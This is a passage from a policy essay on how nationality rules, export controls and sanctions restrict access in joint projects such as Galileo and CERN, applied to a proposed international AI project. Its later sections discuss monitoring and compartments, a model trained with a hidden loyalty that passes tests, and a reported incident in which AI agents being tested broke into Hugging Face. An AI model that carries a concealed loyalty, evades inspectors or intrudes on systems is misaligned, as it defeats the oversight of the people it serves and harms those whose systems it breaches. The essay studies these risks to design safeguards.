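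If that was China's aim, it failed, but Europe could not make China move its signal either. In *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, Dinerman thought a threat to sell weapons to Taiwan might be Europe's only leverage. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* reported that years of talks about the overlap had made little progress. China had more influence over Galileo's secure signal through its own satellites than through its partnership in the project.

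### What BeiDou got from Europe

The best-supported claim about what BeiDou got from Europe is that it got atomic clocks. The head of the Swiss company Temex Neuchâtel Time told SpaceNews that the Chinese government had contracted to buy 18 to 20 rubidium clocks, apparently for navigation satellites. Dinerman describes them as hydrogen masers, which are more accurate, but the manufacturer was in a better position to know.

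The evidence that China copied the clocks is much weaker. Astrospace's *Il sistema di navigazione BeiDou e le sue radici europee* (2020), which draws on Reuters, says China got 20 Swiss clocks between 2003 and 2007 and failed to buy others from the European company EADS. It says Chinese engineers could plausibly have reverse-engineered the Swiss clocks, and cites a Chinese report that a state laboratory had built ten rubidium clocks. But that laboratory might have developed its own design, or learned only a few things from the Swiss one.

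China might also have been able to buy the clocks without joining Galileo, since Temex, which sold them, was a private company in a country outside the EU. Membership may have helped China's engineers meet suppliers and learn what a good clock should do, but nobody seems to have shown how much this contributed. BeiDou began worldwide service in 2020, probably thanks mostly to China's own spending and its decision to keep building satellites throughout the partnership.

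### Britain on the inside

Britain had contributed far more than China. Industry representatives said Britain had provided about 12% of Galileo's annual funding since 2003 and won about 15% of the contracts, according to the Centre for European Reform's *A hitchhiker’s guide to Galileo and Brexit* (2018). Surrey Satellite Technology made the navigation electronics, and the British subsidiary of the Canadian company CGI was developing the encryption for the PRS. Britain also hosted sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island, and had agreed to host the backup security centre at Swanwick, near Southampton.

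In January 2018, while Britain was still an EU member, the Commission's secretary-general warned in a letter that British involvement in discussions about Galileo's later development "could irretrievably compromise the integrity" of the system. The UK government's *Technical Note*, published that May, quotes the letter and objects to Britain's exclusion from those discussions. The EU also moved Galileo's backup security centre to Spain, a decision that Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May* links to the sensitivity of the PRS.

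Companies felt the effects before Britain left the EU. According to the UK government, some contracts restricted work to EU nationals and companies based in the EU. Contractors had to plan how to meet these conditions after March 2019, when Britain was due to leave, and ESA expected British companies to move their work to the Continent by then. An engineer in Britain who had helped write the encryption software could therefore lose the right to maintain it, even if nobody doubted her conduct or vetting.

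British officials had sat on Galileo's security bodies, so the British government knew exactly what it was losing. This knowledge did not enable Britain to keep its access, just as it had not under the McMahon Act in 1946.

### Whether the law required exclusion

Michel Barnier, the EU's chief negotiator, argued that Britain had brought this on itself by leaving. He said in a speech that the rules on Galileo had "been in place for a long time" and that Britain knew them well (Banks 2018, *Barnier*). According to Murphy, he also pointed out that Britain was among the states that had approved them. In 2018 Britain made regulations to apply the 2011 Decision at home, according to the UK government's *Guidance for applicants the Public Regulated Service (Galileo) Regulations 2018*.

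British ministers and officials replied that the EU had a choice. One government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain had been involved almost since Galileo began and so was not in the same position as other non-members. The *Technical Note* proposed that Britain give up its place at meetings unrelated to security and any say over most agreements with other non-members. In return, Britain wanted unrestricted use of the PRS, attendance at security meetings, and the right to compete for all contracts and to make security modules.

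Under the 2011 Decision, a non-member can use the PRS if it signs one agreement on protecting classified information and another on access. The second agreement may also let it make receivers, but not security modules. Barnier was therefore right that the existing rules did not allow one of Britain's main demands. A House of Commons committee concluded in April 2018 that the EU could exclude Britain from the PRS, according to European Sources Online's *UK can be excluded from Galileo Public Regulated Service* (2018).

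But the EU could have made an exception for Britain, because the European Parliament and Council had passed the Decision by the ordinary legislative procedure and could have amended it the same way. The Decision also distinguishes between members and non-members, and in early 2018 Britain was still a member. The EU chose to keep Britain out of talks about the future as a precaution, which was reasonable because British officials would still have known in 2019 what they had learned in 2018.

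Both sides were worried about depending on others. The EU had built Galileo so that it would not depend on another power for navigation, and letting a non-member make the security modules would have brought back some of that dependence. Britain would not rely on a signal for its weapons unless it could check how the signal worked, and the *Technical Note* says that access only as a user would not give enough assurance of this. Meeting either side's minimum condition for trusting the system would therefore have come close to creating the dependence the other feared.

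In June 2018, according to the Centre for European Reform, the Commission was offering talks on access to the PRS, observer status in the agencies for the EU's space programme and the right to bid for some contracts. Britain would have had no part in generating or encrypting the signal. Britain rejected these terms, and late that year Theresa May, the prime minister, announced that the country's armed forces would not use Galileo. The EU shut Britain out of the design work, but Britain decided that the service was not worth using without that role.

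The EU kept to terms that Britain had accepted as a member, so this was not capture. But those terms were written when no large member had ever left the EU. Founders of a joint AI project would do better to decide at the start what a departing member keeps, before any of them knows who will leave. They might still refuse to let a former member see new security work, but they could promise it continued use of existing models.

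### Why Britain's contribution did not protect it

The UK government warned that excluding British companies from security work could delay Galileo by up to three years and add as much as €1 billion to its cost. GeoConnexion's *Galileo latest salvo in war of words* reports that the UK Space Agency also wrote to 13 companies to remind them that they needed security authorisation. The letter implied that Britain might stop them from taking their knowledge to other countries.

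The *Technical Note* also mentioned the island sensor stations, which LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) calls a "gentle reminder". Under the 2011 Decision, however, hosting a station does not entitle a non-member to the PRS. Britain also raised its past payments. It had agreed to leave the EU's space assets out of the financial settlement for its departure, and said it had done so on the understanding that it would keep full access. China had made a similar claim on Dubna's buildings and equipment, also after it had paid.

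None of this changed the EU's position, and it carried on without British companies in the most sensitive work. It is hard to tell whether the predicted delay occurred. The PRS was still approaching its initial operating capability in July 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*. But Europe had also lost access to Russian rockets in 2022, which delayed satellite launches for reasons unrelated to Britain.

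### Britain without Galileo

Britain first responded by planning its own system. Many observers expected it to be much like Galileo, according to Inside GNSS's *The rocky road to a UK GNSS*. The government dropped that plan in 2020 and began to look at "new options", including satellites in different orbits, according to Research Professional News' *The government goes back to the drawing board*. By November 2024 it had no plans to replace Galileo with a British system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Galileo System* (2024).

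The position had changed little by 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Galileo System* (2025) records a minister saying that Britain no longer takes part in Galileo, that the public can use its open signal, and that British forces have access to the secure American GPS service. Britain had also lost EGNOS, a related EU service that makes satellite positioning more reliable for aircraft. In March 2026 a transport minister was still considering the costs and benefits of rejoining it, according to Westminster Brief's *European Geostationary Navigation Overlay Service* (2026).

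The UK government's *UK Space Strategy*, published in September 2026, gives priority to systems that do not rely on navigation satellites, with £248 million for a national timing centre and £71 million for eLoran, a network of ground-based radio transmitters. The *UK Space Strategy Technical Delivery Annex* lists no navigation spending for joining Galileo, though it does list funding for related research through ESA. Britain remains a member of ESA, which designs Galileo's satellites, but lost access to the secure signal because the EU decides who may use it.

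Britain may be able to return to Galileo. The University of Leicester's *UK EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* urges it to negotiate access to the PRS on Norway's model, accepting EU security oversight and contributing to the cost. This would give Britain roughly the role it turned down in 2018.

China never had access to Galileo's secure signal but now owns a global navigation system, while Britain, which helped to develop the signal's encryption, relies on the United States for secure navigation. This is probably because China kept a complete programme going at home, whereas British companies specialised in parts of a shared system and had no British constellation to put them in. Britain could manage without Galileo because an ally let it use GPS, but a partner shut out of a joint AI project might have no friendly supplier, especially if the strongest AI power had shut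 it out.

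## How export controls and sanctions bar some nationals from joint work

Britain lost its place in Galileo under rules it had helped to pass, but a member of a joint body can also lose access under a law it had no part in making. The United States controls who may receive certain American technology, and those controls cover conversations as well as shipments. In a joint body that works on American soil or with American equipment, US law may therefore prevent some staff from doing their jobs.

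### An Indian engineer joins the laboratory

Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export". Suppose a Tennessee laboratory owned by several governments hires an Indian engineer to work on a machine whose designs are on the US Commerce Department's list of controlled technology. Explaining the designs to her counts as an export to India, even though nobody plans to send them there.

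According to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the laboratory needs a licence to share technology with her if it would need one to send the same technology to India. The rule doesn't apply if she has US citizenship, permanent residence (a green card) or protection as a refugee. It also doesn't stop the laboratory from hiring her, so she could have a contract and a work permit while her colleagues still waited for a licence to tell her how the machine works.

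The answer also depends on what they tell her. Controlled technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Source code, the readable form of a program, can also count, but the compiled version that a computer runs does not, according to a copy of the regulation in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*. She might therefore be allowed to run the machine's control software but not to read its source code.

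If she later became a British citizen, the laboratory would need a licence only if it needed one for Britain, because BIS normally goes by a person's most recent citizenship. This would be true even if she kept her Indian passport and her relatives and loyalties had not changed. Where someone's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, which are more informative than the date on a passport.

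Her employer can matter as much as her citizenship. Suppose she came from an Indian organisation on the Entity List, a US list of foreign bodies under special restrictions. If she had resigned, the laboratory could treat her like any other Indian national. But if she were only on sabbatical, BIS would treat anything released to her as released to the organisation, and the laboratory would need a licence even for technology it could otherwise share freely with Indians. By the same reasoning, a secondee from a listed institute would be harder to admit than a compatriot who had resigned from it. This fits Hammarskjöld's argument that people who expect to return to an employer have reason to keep serving it.

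A licence for one engineer doesn't necessarily allow her to share what she learns with the others. If she explains the machine to a Brazilian colleague, that can be a deemed re-export to Brazil, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*. A laboratory with staff from thirty countries might have to check thirty sets of licensing rules before holding a design meeting.

### Research that people intend to publish

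Most university scientists never deal with these rules, because the controls exempt fundamental research. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The researchers must intend to publish, but their work qualifies even if no journal accepts the paper.

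CERN's work fits this description well, but the exemption covers only technology that arises from the research. If a company lends a laboratory a machine along with its confidential repair manual, the exemption doesn't cover the manual, even if physicists use it in fundamental research.

A joint AI project that planned to keep its model weights and training methods secret would lose most of this protection. That secrecy would make the project worth joining, but it would also bring more of its work under nationality rules. The project could still publish some safety research, and foreign staff could work on that freely.

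### American technology in other countries' workplaces

A second set of controls, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers military technology and still applies after the technology leaves the United States. These rules are stricter about nationality. Boston College's *Key Definitions* says that releasing military technical data to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to every country where the foreigner has ever held citizenship. A release to the Indian engineer who became British would therefore count as an export to India as well as Britain.

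The State Department, which runs these controls, used to require separate approval for many foreign employees of companies in allied countries. Employers had to collect details of their staff's origins, which raised privacy and human rights objections in those countries. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) eased the rule for employees with two nationalities and for those from a third country.

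The current US rule, eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, covers international organisations as well as companies and governments. An organisation permitted to hold unclassified American defence technology can share it with regular employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. These employees must normally sign a non-disclosure agreement and be in one of those countries or the United States.

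A Dutch engineer at a laboratory in the Netherlands would qualify, but a colleague with both Dutch and Moroccan citizenship would not, because the rule covers people who are nationals only of listed countries. A South Korean would not qualify either, although South Korea is one of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. The other eight are the United States and seven countries on the list.

Where local law prevents an employer from using that exemption, eCFR gives another route. Either the employee holds a security clearance from the host government, or the employer screens her for substantial contacts with restricted countries, such as a home, regular travel or a salary there. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify her. This screening is a better test of risk than nationality because it looks at the ties a foreign government could use. But the employer must keep the screening records for five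 years and show them to the State Department on request. In a joint body, the United States could then inspect files on the private lives of other members' nationals, while those members would have no equal right to inspect files on Americans.

A civilian AI model would probably not fall under these military rules, but they could apply if the project used American weapons data to test whether its model was dangerous.

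### NASA and the national laboratories

Licences let governments decide case by case, but the United States also excludes some nationalities more broadly. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it or NASA certifies that the work poses no security risk. The ban concerned institutions, but in 2013 officials applied it to individuals when they turned Chinese nationals away from an astronomy conference at a NASA centre in California. Other astronomers threatened a boycott, and Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, said it did not require the exclusion. NASA then reversed the decision.

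In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese nationals from its buildings and computer networks, including people with valid US visas. Some had been working on NASA projects as contractors or university researchers. Their visas still allowed them to stay in the country, but they could no longer do that work.

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have been more open, but a law passed in December 2024 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Many Chinese nationals still work in unclassified research at the others. In a June 2026 letter, published in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), two Republican senators cite the department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs.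 Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

Some people may appear in more than one of these categories, so adding the figures together could count them twice. The figures count people with access, not cases of theft, so they show that a hostile intelligence service would have many people to approach but not how often it succeeded.

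Eleven senators had already asked for a complete ban in January. They argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people overseas, and that the department cannot properly vet so many applicants, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). A bill to restrict access had been before Congress since March 2025, but Democrats were blocking it in committee, according to the June letter. In August 2026, RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency relaying an American report, described another bill that would bar citizens of the same five countries from all 17 laboratories. The energy secretary could make exceptions after consulting counterintelligence officials and giving 30 days' notice, according to Vesti, also Russian state media.

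### What the bans protect, and what they cost

The best argument for these rules is that people learn by working together. BIS justifies its reviews by saying that working side by side is the most effective way to disclose design know-how. At Dubna, for example, a hydraulic engineer became a particle physicist within a few years. No government can take back a skill once someone has learned it, so controls have to come before the work starts.

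A ban also costs less to run than a thorough investigation of every applicant. It may be the safer choice where the secrets are very valuable and investigators cannot check a person's past. The senators' argument about pressure from Beijing is plausible for someone who plans to return to China or has parents there. But it applies equally to many Chinese people with green cards, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

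*Benefits of International Collaboration to U.S. National and Economic Security*, by Mason, Holtkamp and colleagues, makes a case for foreign researchers, drawing on interviews with research teams at Los Alamos, the laboratory Mason directs. International collaborations contributed to almost half of the laboratory's publications on seismic methods, which the United States uses to detect nuclear tests. Other countries supplied data on types of rock and explosion that American scientists could not easily study at home. Some of the young foreigners who came to work on the subject later became US citizens and permanent employees.

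This is useful evidence of what would be lost under a very strict policy, though it comes from people with an interest in keeping the collaborations. Their main partners in seismic work were Italy, France and Britain, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a ban on Chinese or Russian citizens. Mason and colleagues also limit information once research moves towards an application, so they are defending openness in basic science, which the fundamental-research exemption already allows.

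The research lost by excluding foreign scientists is hard to measure. There is no record of the work a rejected applicant would have done, and foreign scientists who never apply don't appear in any figures. Researchers could compare teams that lost staff under the new rules with similar teams that had no affected staff, but the available figures mostly count people, not research output. Neither supporters nor opponents of a ban have good grounds for saying exactly how much research it prevents or how much theft it stops.

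### Russian scientists at CERN and ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the governments on CERN's Council decided together not to renew CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. This decision did not depend on one powerful member's law. The Belarusian agreement ended in June 2024 and the Russian one on 30 November 2024. About 500 people linked to Russian institutes lost their access to CERN, and other groups had to take over the detector equipment those institutes had looked after.

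CERN's decision applied to scientists according to their employer rather than their nationality. A Russian at an Italian university could continue working at CERN, and some people kept their place by finding jobs at institutes elsewhere. This was fairer to individuals than a nationality ban, and it ended ties with institutions that answered to the Russian state. It was less useful against spying, because a spy can also change employers.

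CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna because the institute is an international organisation. A physicist employed there could stay on a CERN experiment while a colleague from a Moscow institute had to leave. Ukraine objected because Russia hosts the Dubna institute and pays most of its budget. The distinction makes legal sense, but a government trying to isolate Russian science would see it as a large exception.

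Russia was not a member of CERN, so the CERN Council could end its participation by letting an agreement expire. Russia has kept its place in ITER because it is a full member and the ITER treaty has no article on expulsion. Scientists under similar sanctions could therefore keep or lose their jobs depending on which treaty their government had signed years earlier.

### Chips and models in late 2026

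The United States has changed its approach to AI several times since January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced a control on model weights. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Companies would have needed licences to export these weights, and BIS would by default have refused them for most countries outside a small group of allies. Some deemed exports would have been exempt.

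The control could also apply to weights trained entirely abroad by foreign staff if they had used chips under US control, as Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains. Poland and Luxembourg, two of the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative, were outside the favoured group. A European laboratory owned by the founders that kept its weights closed might have needed US permission to send them to those two countries.

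The Trump administration never enforced this rule and formally withdrew it in a new rule released on 16 November 2026. The new rule was to take effect on publication, which BIS expected on 19 November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the change removes the control on weights. No general licensing requirement written specifically for model weights remains, although existing controls on technology and source code could still cover some of a project's work.

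The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that about 40 countries already needed licences for advanced AI chips, as did companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever they operated. The November rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that file reports. Sales to China are allowed under conditions, such as the cap listed in the Federal Register for a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200, which limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to American customers.

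The November rule also covers remotely rented computing. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a threshold amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Europe's Jupiter supercomputer has about 32 times that many processors. Chips already installed may need a new authorisation if the data centre later starts serving such a company.

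If a joint AI project in Geneva gave a Chinese partner company a substantial share of its computing, the project's chip supplier could need an American licence, even if every other member had approved the arrangement. A Chinese researcher on the project's own payroll might cause no difficulty under this rule, which depends on where a company has its headquarters. She could still face difficulty under the deemed-export rule if she visited a site in the United States.

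### The order that locked out a company's own staff

The US government can quickly go beyond its published rules, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. Citizens of allied countries got no exemption, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

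Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, replied that the method in question had revealed nothing other available models couldn't find. The foreign staff lost access because the order covered everyone without the right status, and neither side's account concerned misconduct by them.

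The order's legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds as unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, so the dispute ended without settling whether the order was lawful.

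President Macron of France warned at a summit that month that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. He was speaking about customers, but partners in a joint project would have more to lose. Under MacAskill's plan, an American company might build the model, so the US government could send that company the same kind of letter. The other founders would keep their shares and votes, but their citizens could not take part in the work.

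It might be easier to restrict only the foreigners in a joint project than it was at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. This gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted. A joint project would know every employee's nationality, so it could exclude the foreigners that evening and keep its American staff at work. If the founders had agreed to give all members access, this would be capture, and it would require neither police nor a vote.

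Before the project began, the founders could ask the United States to pass a law exempting the project's approved staff from separate licences and limiting emergency orders against them. Existing arms rules already make some allowances for international organisations, so such a law is plausible. But Congress could repeal the exemption, much as it overrode Britain's wartime agreements in 1946. Copies of the model abroad would protect the partners only if staff there could run it when their American colleagues were legally unable to help.

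## Dividing access by nationality inside a joint AI project

The June 2026 order that barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its new models covered every foreign national. The founders of a joint AI project could instead open some parts of the work to staff from every member and restrict others to a few named people. The Manhattan Project similarly used compartments to keep British scientists out of plutonium production. For each part of the joint project, the founders would have to ask what a disloyal employee could take home and what someone from a partner country could notice by working on it.

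| Part of the project | What an insider could carry away | What a partner's national could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The programs that train the model, which are useful only with chips and data | Changes that make the model treat one member differently |
| Research insights | Methods that fit in a person's memory, including which approaches failed | Lines of research that the host is hiding |
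| Model weights | A finished model that runs on any suitable hardware | Unexplained copies or requests for access |
| Safety tests | Test questions, and hints on how to pass them | Bad results missing from reports to the council |
| Data-centre operation | Details of the hardware, and perhaps the drives themselves | Machines running work that nobody has declared |
| Security logs | A guide to the weak points in the defences | Who opened which files, and when |

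Some posts let people notice a great deal while giving them little to steal. An engineer who reads the security logs could see that someone had copied the model's weights, even if she had no access to the weights herself. She would also learn where the defences were weak, which an intelligence service would value, though probably less than the model. A researcher who knows the best training methods can take that knowledge home, but it wouldn't help her find out whether the host had secretly copied the model.

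A host that fears theft will probably let its partners work on the safety tests but restrict the data centre and the logs to its own citizens. The partners should be wary of that offer, because copying a model doesn't change its behaviour, so safety testers couldn't tell if the host had copied it. Sharing the tests also carries risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that testing whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves national secrets, which might leak to the other side. They think rivals may be better suited to cooperating on verification, meaning ways to check that each side is keeping an agreement.

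If the host's security office could create a new compartment without telling anyone, it could hide forbidden work there. To prevent this, the founders could require every compartment to include staff from at least two other members. They could also give the council a full list of compartments, even if most delegates are not allowed to know what each one contains.

### What AI proposals say about disloyal staff

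According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), RAND found that an AI developer may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. In a joint project, that help would probably come from the host government, so protecting the project from outside theft could make it easier for the host to seize the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse plans for a single project under the direct control of the US government. The dangers she lists include theft of the weights and misuse of the model by its own developers, both possible before any public release. Technical staff would learn of new dangers first, so she wants a dissent channel that must resolve their complaints, not just record them. A representative would argue each case so that the person complaining could stay anonymous. For emergencies she suggests something like CRITIC, a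 system that American agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to arrive from nine and a half hours to less than one.

In this plan the warnings go to the project's board and the US executive branch, which makes sense for an American project. In a joint project, a Korean engineer who thought the US government was taking over would need a channel that also reached the Korean government. The founding agreement would have to exempt such warnings from any secrecy rule like the UN's.

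Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in effect ask how the United States and China could check each other's AI work. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and they also describe checks on the machines. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs in another data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. If the register accounted for nearly all the chips' hours, too few would remain for a large secret training run. The register would be weaker evidence against the host secretly running a copy of a finished model, because that can take far less computing.

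Another suggestion is to keep the weights inside one data centre and watch it closely. A slow connection to the outside would delay any attempt to copy them. If a model took up two terabytes and the building's only outgoing link carried one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), copying it out would take about 23 days. But a host that controlled the building could carry the drives out by hand, so people from partner countries would still have to watch the doors.

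### Leaks and warnings in numbers

A simple calculation shows how the number of people with access affects the risk of theft and the chance of catching a takeover. Its probabilities are all invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for an AI laboratory.

Suppose that n people can reach the weights, and that each has a chance q of leaking them, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Now suppose that the host tries to divert the weights to its own use, and that m partner nationals are in a position to see it. If each has a chance p of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. With q at 2% and p at 30%, the results are:

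| People with access | Partner nationals among them | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone notices a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 64% | 83% |
| 50 | 0 | 64% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 18% | 83% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

Cutting the group from 50 to ten makes a leak much less likely, and if the five partner nationals stay, a diversion is as easy to catch as before. Removing those five as well lowers the chance of a leak from 18% to 10%, but leaves nobody from a partner country to notice a diversion. The founders should therefore reduce the number of people with access before they consider restricting it by nationality.

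How many partner nationals to admit depends partly on how likely it seems that the host country will ever try to divert the weights. If that chance is 10% and the group starts with five host citizens, the first partner national lowers the chance of an undetected diversion by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by about 1.8. The second lowers the chance of an undetected diversion by another 2.1 points, but the third lowers it by only 1.5, which is less than the added risk of a leak. The founders would therefore admit two partner nationals if they thought a diversion and a leak equally bad, and five if they thought a diversion three times as bad.

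The host will not accept the partners' weighting of the two risks, because a leak would harm it but its own takeover would not. No formula can settle that disagreement. The 83% figure is also only the chance that somebody notices what is happening, not that anyone can stop it.

The calculation also assumes that people act independently. They don't if one intelligence service directs several of them, as the Soviet mission directed its nationals at the UN. If such a service controls all ten people with access, and there is a 2% chance that it orders them to steal, the chance of a leak is 2% instead of 18%, but the leak would be much worse. One person could bring out part of the training code, another could describe the data, and a third could remember the settings that made the training work. The service could then combine what they brought. Compartments therefore protect a project much less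 against coordinated theft than against people stealing independently.

Five inspectors from one country are likewise less useful than five from different countries. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any one partner government has secretly agreed to ignore a takeover, perhaps in return for a copy of the model. If all five inspectors obey the same government, there is a 20% chance that none will report the takeover. If they obey five governments that decide separately, the chance that all five governments have agreed to ignore it is about 0.03%. But even inspectors from five countries will all miss a diversion if they rely on the same log and the host has altered it.

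### Splitting the key to the weights

The founders could avoid trusting any one person or government with the stored weights. They would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key, which is a very long number, and divide the key using a threshold scheme. With nine founders and a threshold of six, any six could reconstruct the key together, but no smaller group could. MacAskill's plan includes a safeguard of this kind alongside its voting rules.

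The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. The secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. For the line y = 7 + 3x, one holder might get the point (1, 10) and another (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and find the secret, 7. Either holder alone could draw a line of any slope through their point, so they could not tell where the original line crosses the axis. A threshold of six needs a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to fix, and each of the nine founders gets one point on its curve. Real schemes do the arithmetic within a finite set of numbers, so that five founders who pooled their points would still find every possible key equally likely.

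Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 don't include the United States, so it could not keep the weights locked by itself. But if any four of the nine founders lost their parts of the key or refused to use them, no one could unlock the weights.

All the founders could inspect such a lock without learning anything about the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

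The lock doesn't protect weights that someone has decrypted to run the model. During training, the weights keep changing, so there is no finished file to lock. When the founders created or reassembled the key, they would also have to stop anyone from keeping a copy.

Some chips can run approved code in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that hides the data inside from the machine's operator. The founders could release the key only to such an area. But Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and a host that kept the chips in its own building would have plenty of time to attack them, so the partners would still want their own engineers beside the machines.

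### When AI systems do the work

A joint AI project may soon need fewer people. Anthropic itself estimated, in its documentation for the Opus 5.5 model, that development had sped up by at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, then studied the company from inside and estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

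This is better evidence than the company's own estimate, but METR still relied on Anthropic's internal data and its version of a capability index. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. None of these figures shows how many people a laboratory needs, because the same staff may be getting more done.

If AI systems replaced 40 of the 50 people in the invented example, the chance of a leak would fall from 64% to 18%. But if the partner nationals were among the 40, nobody from a partner country would remain to notice a diversion. The host could describe their removal as an efficiency measure and would not have to expel them. Any foreigners who remained would also have much less power to stop the work by walking out.

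The project could also use AI systems as inspectors. A thousand copies of a model could read every line of the security logs, which human inspectors could not do. But copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so the calculation should treat them as closer to one inspector than to a thousand.

Human evaluators already depend on AI in this way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, spending a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called "significantly worse" than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). When METR later worked at Anthropic, the company gave it free use of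 its AI, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. There is no sign that this distorted the results. Still, inspectors should not have to rely on the host's AI to search for evidence against the host, so a joint project should let them bring a model from another developer.

Whoever controlled the training could also try to give the finished model a hidden loyalty to one member, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that member when something important was at stake. The other members would then use it willingly, and the favoured member would not have to steal weights or win a vote. Bucknall and colleagues raise a related worry about backdoors, or hidden ways in, that one rival could place in jointly built infrastructure.

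Testing a model might miss a hidden loyalty. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings tested. People who followed the training from the start would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty, because they could check what went into the model. This is a good reason to give a few partner nationals access to the training code and data, even though these are among the most valuable things to steal. For example, staff from several members could jointly approve each change to the training and keep a record for others to check.

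Scher and Thiergart suggest giving AI systems an open set of agreed principles instead, such as refusing to violate international agreements. If this worked, the host could not get the model to help with a takeover, and the model would do some of what NATO's planners had hoped for from mixed crews. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time with a few years' work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable models. A host with the weights could also try to train these principles out of the model, so the founders would still need to control the weights.

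### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

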